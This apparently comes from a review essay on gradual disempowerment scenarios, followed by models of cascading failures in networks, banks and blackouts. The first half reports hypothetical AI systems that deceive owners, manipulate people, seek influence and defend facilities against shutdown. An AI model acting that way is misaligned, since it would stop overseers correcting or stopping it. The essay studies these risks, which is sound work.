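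## Arguments that an automated economy could stop serving people

The disempowerment pathway does not require any system to malfunction. Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagined how it might begin at a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want wages, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the end customer, a mother, wants to drive her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a management program, because each change raises profit. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the company starts selling to other automated firms, which put the batteries in lorries that carry raw materials between factories. If every company did the same, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone. Alexander called this an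 ascended economy.

Alexander also saw why this might not happen. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and so on, so any chain of orders should lead back to a person who wants something. Chains of ownership should lead back to people too. He thought this could fail only by accident. A firm that turns steel into mining robots and a firm that uses mining robots to produce steel might keep trading when nobody else wanted either product. Small mismatches might also accumulate. If each of a hundred layers of suppliers serves its customer 99 per cent as well as it should, and the losses multiply, the last layer serves the final consumer only 37 per cent as well as it should. But customers usually complain or go elsewhere when a supplier disappoints them, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why they would stop correcting such errors.

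Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that an automated economy could stop serving people because machine learning works best on goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign can find out by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't use that method to find out whether Alice would help create the society he wants. People therefore give software a measurable target in place of what they value, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes. When meeting the target no longer serves what they value, they notice and adjust it. Christiano expects these adjustments to become too complicated for people, who will then automate them using another measurable target. Law enforcement might reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into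 thinking that their money makes a difference. Since software could also pursue the appearance of prosperity, which is easy to measure, people might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) turns these ideas into a story that ends in extinction. In the first version, 1a, technology companies sell software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, because firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms close deals faster than firms with human negotiators, so they increasingly trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials,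 builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they need nothing from outside the group, which Critch calls the production web. One member develops engineering software and uses it to improve the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Each firm now tries, roughly, to maximise production in its sector. Human-run banks are too slow, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would have used to monitor them. Lawyers cannot build a case, because they would have to show harm to consumers, who are getting plentiful goods at very low prices. Even the firms' directors cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are a threat, they depend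 on the firms for basic needs, and the facilities are too widespread and well defended to shut down. The firms no longer have any reason to please people. They use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then tells the story twice more with different details.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
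|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that software takes first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Banks | Firms abandon them for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some automate and keep the firms' business |
| Regulators | Lose the paper trail | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance |
| Attempts to stop the firms | Come too late | Come too late | Governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them |
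| Ending | People run out of essential resources | The same | The same |

Version 1c is the most informative because people in it notice the problem and respond. Countries do compete for business by relaxing rules, but Critch does not explain why every large country would keep doing so once its own citizens' survival was at stake. He also does not estimate how fast the firms would use up water or oxygen, so it is hard to judge how much time people would have.

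### A process that continues whoever takes part

Critch attributes the common ending to what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing only that friend's.

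A robust process usually has a control loop that keeps it on course, and in the production web that loop is competition. Firms that produce more quickly and cheaply grow, while slower ones shrink or copy them. The details can vary. If managers keep their jobs for longer, engineers lose theirs first, and if banks automate, they do the work that digital currencies would otherwise have done. Critch does not call the loop an agent, because he thinks the term would confuse more than it helps. Repairing or closing one firm would achieve little, since a rival would take over its role. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure or find ways for firms to cooperate.

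The process could be fast. In version 1d, automated organisations trade in a new digital currency, dominate the economy within about a year, and then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch also describes a "flash war" between two countries that each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked. In one variant, a faulty detection system launches the weapons itself, and in another it misinforms the people in charge, who follow their orders and launch them. Everyone dies in both variants because the danger comes from the policy of answering threats with threats.

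Critch's stories cannot show that a process is robust, because he chose how each one ends. Better evidence would come from real cases in which the participants changed and the outcome did not. Critch cites the pressure on AI companies to lower their safety standards when rivals do, but he adds that policy researchers have also found races to the top. Such processes are not always harmful, and he supports a proposal for market-like competition to develop better ways of regulating AI.

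### Whether loyal firms would harm their owners

In the comments on the post, Christiano asked at what point a firm aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it did what they wanted, would use its resources against their interests. Such a firm would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why firms produce and save a great deal, but it does not determine what the owners do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, a management program that served the shareholders would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. Christiano concluded that the programs in the story must each be misaligned, which is the familiar technical problem.

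Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a company's directors at first meet regularly with their automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the executive to act with fewer meetings. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch added that a number very close to 1 is not the same as 1, because multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero. That calculation assumes that the errors compound and that nobody corrects them, which is the point at issue. Christiano answered that a program that keeps its directors happy while drifting from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

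The premise they dispute is how much a firm gives up by continuing to serve people. Both think that the long-run cost of supporting humanity is small. Christiano inferred that firms that ignore people would gain ground very slowly. He imagined an economy whose members save 99 per cent of their income on average, while he saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, his share of it would have fallen by about half. A simple model suggests that he would lose even less. If everyone lives on investments that earn the same return, then

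$$\frac{\text{later share}}{\text{original share}} = G^{\,(s/\bar{s})\,-\,1}$$

where *G* is the growth of the whole economy, *s* is one owner's saving rate and *s̄* is the average rate.

| Owner's saving rate (average 99%) | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth | Growth in the owner's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | about 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | about 4,300-fold |
| 50% | 1% | about 105-fold |

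If meeting human needs takes a small part of income, competition barely matters. If it takes half, people lose almost all their relative influence but still end up about a hundred times richer. The model also assumes that owners keep their property. Christiano thought such competition would most obviously cause harm through insecure property rights or war between blocs with different saving rates.

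Critch thought the early advantage of ignoring human values could be much larger. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction that cares only about efficiency makes the economy more productive, and the other culture copies it to keep up. The production-maximising parts of the two cultures then cooperate better than the cultures themselves do. Christiano asked for a concrete example, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. Software can reach terms that suit its owners, as when pricing algorithms settle on high prices, but this is much less than a worldwide alliance of producers against everyone else. Christiano's argument is stronger here, because Critch never fully explains how the producers would come to cooperate so well.

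Another participant, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would let this happen. At the time, the world economy was about $130 trillion, of which the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion. A few governments could therefore force a slowdown, and they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would know what was coming. Critch estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out, against about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single system. By 2024 he had raised his estimate for extinction through a gradual loss of control to 50 per cent. These estimates are his personal judgements and do not follow from the stories.

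Christiano thought people might become unable to undo automation. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he described a collective system of machines that had become much more powerful than humans. People would have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from dismantling it because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would by then be a machine that opposed the change. He and Critch agree that automation could become irreversible, but disagree about whether firms loyal to their owners would ever let that happen.

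### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think a more important reason, and one easier to overlook, is that economies, states and cultures have so far been unable to run without people.

Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a government that treats its people badly enough risks a revolt or police who refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Culture depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with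 them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a lasting belief could be.

AI could remove the need for people in each case. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Software that can do almost any mental task might leave no other work for them. Firms and students might also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement. In culture, Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and users can now easily bring out the same personality in other companies' models. Sydney did little damage, but it may be an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

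The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less control over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy or because supplying them with food is no longer profitable. Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival, but relative disempowerment could also be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

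Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another shifts the burden to the second. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend for money on a government that no longer depended on their taxes, so the solution would work only if the government stayed loyal to them. Companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The same incentives to automate affect companies, ministries and media at once, so there may be no unaffected institution to act as a check. The harms also reinforce one another, as in Bales's polycrisis model.

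The evidence for dependence is historical and does not show how strong the effect is. Norway remains a democracy despite earning a great deal from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Institutions built while people were needed might outlast that need, at least for a time, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how long.

### Criticisms and replies

Tom Davidson made the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. Because ownership is very unequal, Davidson expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people, but he sees little reason why those people would lose control as well. A few dozen people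 run the leading governments and AI companies, and if they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn of the danger and could agree to avoid it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that owning something does not guarantee control of it. Property rights exist only while a state enforces them, so Davidson's answer relies on the state even more heavily. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected money that medieval kings could spend, but the present king has almost no say in how the government spends tax revenue. Another commenter objected that British kings resisted losing power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew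 James II, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. The history shows that owners can lose control of their revenue, but suggests that they may fight to keep it.

The critics also disagree with Kulveit about whom AI systems would serve. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on *Gradual disempowerment*, argued that people with loyal, capable AI advisers would ask them where a new arrangement was likely to lead and would reject one that ended in total disempowerment. Kulveit answered that companies and governments, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and that they will align it with their own interests. He thinks even prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. An adviser that obeyed the law might tell a citizen that the government needed massive reform and then refuse to help bring it about. Another of the paper's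 authors said the main question was how much competitors would lose by cooperating. If they would lose little, people might be fine, but if they would lose a lot, people might end up disempowered even though they saw it coming. Christiano and Critch had disputed a similar question four years earlier.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if AI does what its users and developers want, because people will voluntarily give it more and more power. Davidson responds to this kind of worry by arguing that giving decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

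Davidson also tried to build the best case for the argument he was criticising. In this version, AI systems that do not seek power spend most resources on worthless aims of their own and give their owners only a little value. People who profit from these systems adopt beliefs that justify using them, and come to see warnings as attacks on their side. Leaders could in principle coordinate, but distrust and ideology stop them. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still less likely than a takeover by power-seeking AI.

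In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and changes in public opinion. People act on what they expect, as when a rumour causes a bank run, so the prospect of losing influence could provoke a fight long before they lost it. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but less clearly a reason to expect a safe outcome, since Jedlička thinks the conflict itself could be highly disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to resist, but mainly to show how they could fail, and neither side estimates how often resistance to a profitable technology succeeds.

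*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions now serve people well enough for people to notice and correct mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, later steps of their argument, including the proposed remedies, need to be reconsidered.

### How much of this depends on software that plans

The firms in the production web run on software that plans, though no single agent directs the whole web. Critch's management program begins as an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and later runs companies and negotiates deals. In version 1d, the organisations leak information to weaken companies' bargaining positions, give homeowners cars and yachts so that they will not support regulation, and send armed drones to persuade national leaders to give up nuclear weapons. Software that did this would meet Carlsmith's conditions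 of agentic planning and strategic awareness. Version 1d is therefore closer to a takeover scenario with many AI systems than to a failure of ordinary networks.

Much of the earlier part of the story could happen without planning software. Companies adopt cheaper methods because their rivals do, and they prefer suppliers that answer quickly. Governments relax rules to attract investment, and managers keep pursuing a measurable target after it has stopped reflecting what they wanted. People did all these things before AI existed, and simple programs can speed them up. The flash war could also happen without planning software, because a false alarm and a standing order to retaliate are enough to start it.

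Planning matters when an economy has to run without people. Programs that follow fixed rules can trade shares or schedule furnaces, but they cannot replace the engineers, lawyers and managers who deal with the unexpected. As long as firms need these workers, the workers keep some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The disempowerment pathway therefore requires more capable software than the example of a grid, a market and a factory did. Today's AI agents make this pathway easier to imagine than it was in 2016, but completing a long task for an employer still falls short of running a company without people.

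Planning also matters when people try to switch the system off. In version 1a the firms' facilities are "well-defended", and something has to direct the defence. The first half of Christiano's essay describes proxy objectives that gradually displace human intentions, although even there the software is sophisticated enough to manipulate people. In the second half, the software is an agent with a strategy, even if nobody designed it to have one. It seeks influence, behaves well while this is useful, and stops behaving well when people can no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation.

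Version 1c depends less on software that plans, because some of the resistance comes from people who need the companies to survive. A government could face the same resistance over a system that doesn't plan. But it can bargain with the people who defend the system, which makes a permanent deadlock less likely. Competition and proxy objectives alone can explain how people lose influence, though the argument that they could never regain it depends mostly on software that plans.

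### Measurements that would test the argument

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they avoid losing it permanently. A useful set of measurements has to cover both, because people could have little influence but a good chance of recovering it, or a great deal of influence that they are about to lose for good.

Workers have received about 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues took from databases in 2024. On these measures, the American economy still consists mainly of people producing things for other people. Labour's share has also stayed stable through a century of mechanisation, which is evidence against the idea that automation always pushes people out. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ from earlier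 machines by replacing people in nearly every mental task, so this history does not settle the question.

Neither labour's share nor the share of consumer spending directly measures how much control people have. Labour's share could fall while people kept control as owners, as Davidson expects, or stay high while employees only approved decisions that software had made. A boom in factory building would lower the share of consumer spending without taking power from anyone. Good pay during the transition would not be a reliable sign of safety either, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

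They therefore propose more direct measures, including AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The table below adds tests that follow from the disputes above.

| Measurement | Result that would support the argument | Result that would count against it |
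|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | A lasting fall that income from property and public payments do not replace | A stable share, or a fall with widely shared ownership |
| Trade between machines | A growing share of output that automated firms sell to each other and that never leads to something a person wants | More automated trade, but with human buyers still at the end of the chain |
| Owners' control | Shareholders or ministers give instructions and the organisation does not change | Owners can redirect or close automated firms at a modest cost |
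| Cost of keeping people involved | Firms with human oversight steadily lose business to firms without it | Supervised firms remain competitive, or rules bind all firms equally |
| Reversibility | People cannot resume a task, or can do so only by cutting off essential services | People regularly take tasks back and run them adequately |

Trade between machines is the easiest of these to misread. A supermarket's software may order milk from a dairy's software thousands of times without a person taking part, but people still drink the milk. Alexander's argument depends on whether a chain of trades ends with a person, so counting automated transactions would overstate the danger. Investigators would have to trace what the goods were for, as economists do when they separate final products from the materials that go into them.

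People can also lose influence in private life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with language models. It distinguishes this "situational" disempowerment from simple deference to a machine and from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also suggests how the situational kind could lead to the structural kind. If teams of people and AI work more cheaply than people alone, but their work reflects people's values less well, competition would favour those teams, and more of the economy would move away from what people want.

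Reversibility is the most important thing to measure because it separates ordinary dependence from permanent loss. A water company could test it by switching off its scheduling software for a week and recording whether its staff could keep the supply running, how much this cost and which skills were missing. If repeated trials took longer and cost more each year, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, even if wages were rising and customers were satisfied. Such trials are more informative than the rate at which people overturn automated decisions, since a low rate could mean that the decisions are good, that reviewers approve everything, or that nobody has the authority to object.

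## Mathematical models of failures that spread between networks

The collapse pathway is easier to quantify than the disempowerment pathway because physicists, engineers and economists have long studied how failures spread. Kasirzadeh cites a model that Sergey Buldyrev and co-authors published in *Nature* in 2010, in which two networks that depend on each other collapse suddenly after damage that either would survive alone. Researchers accept the mathematics but disagree about how closely power grids, data networks and banks resemble the model.

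### Random networks and the giant component

A network model consists of nodes, such as power stations or computers, and links between them. To build a random network, a modeller takes a large number of nodes and links pairs of them at random. The average number of links per node is called the average degree, *k*. If *k* is below 1, the network consists of small fragments, but if *k* is above 1, a sizeable share of all the nodes belong to one connected piece, called the giant component. Modellers of failure usually treat the giant component as the working part of the network and count every node outside it as failed, because a power station disconnected from the main grid is not serving it.

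Now suppose that a shock destroys nodes at random and a fraction *p* of them survive. Let *P* be the share of the original nodes that still work, meaning that they survived and belong to the giant component. A surviving node is outside the giant component only if none of its links reach it. On average it has *kP* links that do, and in a random network the chance of having none is exp(−*kP*). Therefore

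$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})$$

When *P* is small, the right-hand side is close to *pkP*, so *P* can be above zero only if *pk* is greater than 1. A network with four links per node therefore keeps a giant component as long as more than 25 per cent of its nodes survive. The network fails gradually, because the giant component shrinks smoothly to zero as the share of surviving nodes falls towards that threshold.

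### A cascade between two networks

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other. In the paper's example, one is a set of power stations and the other is the set of computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs electricity from that station, so if either fails, the other fails too. The links within each network are random and independent of the links within the other. Stations that are neighbours on the grid therefore usually have computers that are far apart in the communications network, which is why failures can keep passing back and forth.

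With four links per node in each network, and a shock that half the stations survive, the model gives the following cascade:

1. The shock destroys half the stations, and their computers lose power. This leaves 50 per cent of the pairs.
2. Some of the surviving stations have lost their connection to the main grid. They stop, and so do their computers. This leaves 39.8 per cent.
3. The loss of those computers breaks up the communications network. More computers lose contact with its main part, and their stations stop. This leaves 25.4 per cent.
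4. The grid breaks up further, which leaves 12.8 per cent.
5. The damage to the communications network is now equivalent to a shock that only 20 per cent of its nodes survive. It needs 25 per cent to hold together, so nothing is left.

A grid that did not need computers would have stopped at the second step, with 39.8 per cent of its stations working.

A short argument gives the final state for any shock. A pair works only if its station belongs to the main part of the grid and its computer belongs to the main part of the communications network. The chance of each is 1 − exp(−*kP*), as before, and because the two sets of links are independent, the chances multiply:

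$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2$$

To find the point of collapse, write *u* for *kP* and rearrange:

$$kp = \frac{u}{(1 - e^{-u})^2}$$

The right-hand side is very large when *u* is close to zero and when *u* is large, so it has a minimum in between, where $e^u = 1 + 2u$. This gives *u* ≈ 1.2564 and *kp* ≈ 2.4554. If *kp* is lower, the only solution is *P* = 0. The pair therefore collapses at *p* = 2.4554/*k*, compared with 1/*k* for a single network, and its working share just before collapse is still 1.2564/*k*. With four links per node, the pair collapses when *p* is about 61 per cent, and its working share drops from about 31 per cent to zero.

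| Nodes that survive the first shock | Working share of a single network | Working share of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 30% | 9% | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

Just below the threshold, the collapse can be slow. If 60 per cent of the nodes survive, the same equations give a cascade of 15 rounds. The working share is down to 36 per cent after the fourth round, then falls by only one and a half to two points a round to 27 per cent after the tenth, and reaches zero by the fifteenth. An operator who saw the losses slow could reasonably conclude that the worst was over. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reports the same long plateau and sudden drop in simulations with 128,000 nodes.

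The model also reverses a standard result about hubs, which are nodes with far more links than the rest. In a single network, hubs keep the remaining nodes connected when nodes fail at random. In a pair of networks that depend on each other, a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links, and it fails when that partner is cut off from its own network. Interdependent networks with hubs are therefore more fragile than those without hubs that have the same average number of links per node.

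Havlin and colleagues simulated the process on a map of Italy, which had a nationwide blackout in 2003. They attached each communications server to the nearest power station and then removed one station. Four servers lost power, three more lost contact with the rest, and the failures passed back and forth between the two networks until they had spread over more than half of the system. The simulation used a real map but did not reconstruct the 2003 blackout.

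The model seems to exaggerate how fragile real networks are. Even without a shock, a pair of networks in the model can work only if they have more than about 2.46 links per node on average. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) reports data on two neighbouring power grids in the southeastern United States, whose nodes had 2.40 and 2.91 links on average. According to the model, the first grid could never have worked if it depended completely on an equally sparse communications network and both were random. Real networks must therefore differ from the model in ways that make them sturdier, either in how their links are arranged or in how much they depend on each other.

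Denser networks collapse only after a large initial shock. With four links per node, the shock must destroy 39 per cent of the nodes before the cascade can destroy the rest. The model is therefore more relevant to what could follow a common-cause failure than to how a small fault could grow.

### Backup power and geography

Many nodes can work without a partner, at least for a while. Some communications servers, for example, have emergency power supplies. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, extended the model to include such nodes. They found that if every computer needs its station but fewer than about 21 per cent of the stations need their computers, the system no longer collapses suddenly. At that threshold, and with four links per node, the communications network shrinks smoothly and reaches zero when about 46 per cent of the stations survive the initial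 shock. A fifth of the power stations are still working after the failures have spread. Failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but a slightly larger shock no longer reduces the working part of the system from a third to nothing.

Backup arrangements therefore do not have to cover everything, but this result depends on random links. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examines networks laid out as a square grid, in which each node connects only to its neighbours. In this model, any dependence between two such networks, however small, makes the collapse abrupt. With complete dependence, the pair fails when fewer than 83 per cent of nodes survive, compared with 59 per cent for one network alone. Real systems probably lie somewhere between the two cases, because power lines and data cables mostly connect nearby places but also include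 long-distance links.

### Load and electric current

The links between Buldyrev's networks represent dependence, but links can also provide support, as when neighbouring power grids share supplies. Brummitt and colleagues studied this second kind of link with a sandpile model, in which grains of sand represent load. Grains fall on nodes at random. When a node has as many grains as links, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too.

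In a simulation of two networks of 2,000 nodes each, the share of nodes with a link to the other network was raised from 0.1 to about 7.5 per cent. The chance of a cascade that overloaded more than half of a given network fell by 70 per cent, because the neighbour absorbed the excess load. Beyond that point the chance rose again, since load could return more easily and the neighbour's own cascades could cross over. The largest cascades across the two networks combined grew as links were added, mainly because extra links increased the total load the system could hold. The owner of each network might therefore add connections that protect that network but make a failure of both more severe. This matters for diffuse risk because the combined danger could grow even though each owner was acting sensibly.

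In most simple models, such as the sandpile, a failed component's load moves to its nearest neighbours. In a real grid, however, the current redistributes over every available path according to physical laws, and can overload a line far away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this difference matters. They took 40 areas of the eastern US grid, removed up to ten nodes from each, and compared two measures of damage. One counted how many generators each node could still reach through the remaining links. The other came from a model that calculated the flow of current, disconnected overloaded lines and cut off customers when supply fell short.

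The two measures showed similar trends on average but agreed poorly in individual cases, with a correlation of only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut few connections caused very large blackouts, so models based on connections alone can understate the danger as well as overstate it. They can also misidentify which parts of the grid are most critical. An earlier paper, which attracted attention from the government and the press, had concluded that attacks on lightly used parts of the grid could do disproportionate harm. In the current-flow model, however, removing the ten nodes that carried the least power blacked out 5 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 72 per cent for the ten busiest.

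Recent work tries to represent operations more closely. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) repeats the warning about models based only on connections and uses a simulation in which a component can run at reduced capacity instead of simply working or failing. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) runs the same simulation on four scenarios based on outage records. In these runs, communications equipment failed along with the power equipment it relied on, but the number of failures generally grew in proportion to the damaged area, and the communications backbone did not collapse. These results are evidence against runaway cascades after regional damage, but they don't test a fault that appears everywhere at once, because each scenario starts with damage in a particular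 area.

Nobody can run such a simulation for every combination of failures, because there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five components out of a thousand. *A Machine Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks* (2026) therefore trains a fast program to predict how severe the simulated cascade would be, so planners can check many more combinations. The program reproduces any mistakes in the simulation used to train it.

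### Why banks can be robust and fragile at once

Lending between banks divides losses among more of them, but it also gives failures more ways to spread. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, simulated 1,000 identical banks that lent to each other at random. Loans to other banks made up 20 per cent of each bank's assets, and each bank could lose 4 per cent of its assets before it failed. If a bank had lent equally to *j* others and one of them repaid nothing, it would lose 20/*j* per cent of its assets. A single default could therefore cause only banks that had lent to four or fewer others to fail.

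Gai and Kapadia then wiped out the outside assets of one bank, such as its mortgages, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each average number of links. When banks had three or four links on average, more than 5 per cent of the system failed in about 80 per cent of the runs. When they had more than eight, this happened in at most five runs out of 1,000, but in each of those runs every bank failed. A bank with eight borrowers survives if one defaults, because it loses only 2.5 per cent of its assets, but fails if two default and it loses 5 per cent. In a dense network, failures therefore rarely start to spread, but if they do, most banks soon have two borrowers in default.

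Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust-yet-fragile". The initial shock was the same size in every run, so a regulator who had seen hundreds of shocks pass harmlessly would have had little warning of a harmful one. In the version of their paper the Bank of England published in 2010, they applied this idea to the years before 2007, when the financial system had withstood fairly large shocks.

The size of the shock can matter too. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that there is a critical loss

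$$\epsilon^* = n\,(a - v)$$

where *n* is the number of banks, *a* is each bank's normal income and *v* is what it must first pay to outsiders such as depositors. The formula adds up the spare money in the whole system. Suppose that ten banks each have £1 million to spare and have borrowed heavily and equally from one another. If one of them loses £9 million, it fails but the others absorb the loss. If it loses £11 million, all ten fail. The arrangement that is safest below the threshold is among the most dangerous above it. For large losses, it is better to have groups of banks with few debts between them, because the failing group's outside creditors then bear more of the loss and the other groups survive.

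*Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), a review of these models, points out that real banks differ greatly in size and that a few have very many links. This makes the system more resilient to the failure of a random bank but more vulnerable to the failure of one of the most connected. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, also found that the sparse, uneven networks typical of real banks are especially prone to contagion. According to Gai and Kapadia, however, simulations of national banking systems suggested limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands.

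Neither model includes a central bank that lends to banks in trouble. A chain of defaults also does not destroy farms or power stations, and governments can guarantee debts or rewrite them. The models show how a dense network could turn one failure into a financial crisis, but the crisis could contribute to the collapse pathway only if it damaged physical supplies or the ability to organise them.

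### What the sizes of blackouts imply

Blackout records provide a partial check on the theory of cascades. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of reports, from 1984 to 2006. For larger blackouts, the chance that one exceeds a given size *s* roughly follows a power law:

$$\Pr(\text{size} > s) \propto s^{-\alpha}$$

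For the western grid, α is close to 1 when size is measured in megawatts of lost power, so doubling the size threshold roughly halves the number of blackouts above it. At the recorded rate, the grid would have about 243 blackouts above 1,000 megawatts in 200 years, 45 above 5,000 and 18 above 10,000. This distribution has a heavy tail. If the chance fell exponentially with size instead, the largest blackouts would be so rare that planners could ignore them.

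With a heavy tail, rare events can account for most of the risk. If the cost of a blackout is proportional to its size and α is 1, blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 megawatts cost as much in total as those between 100 and 1,000. If the cost is proportional to size raised to the power of 1.5, they cost about three times as much. Using the western records, Carreras and colleagues estimated that blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carry nearly three times the risk of medium-sized ones under the first assumption and about twelve times under the second. The second assumes that bigger blackouts last longer. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found no significant correlation between size and duration in the same body of records, so the lower estimate is better supported.

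The records also give little reason to rule out blackouts larger than any so far. The largest in the western data cut 30,390 megawatts, while the whole western grid supplies about 150,000. Blackouts above 10,000 megawatts came about once every 11 years, so if α stayed at 1 for blackouts up to the size of the whole grid, the whole grid would fail about once every 165 years. Hines, Apt and Talukdar used a method from natural-disaster planning to estimate that the worst North American blackout in a century would cut 186,000 megawatts. They also found that large blackouts had not become less frequent over the period.

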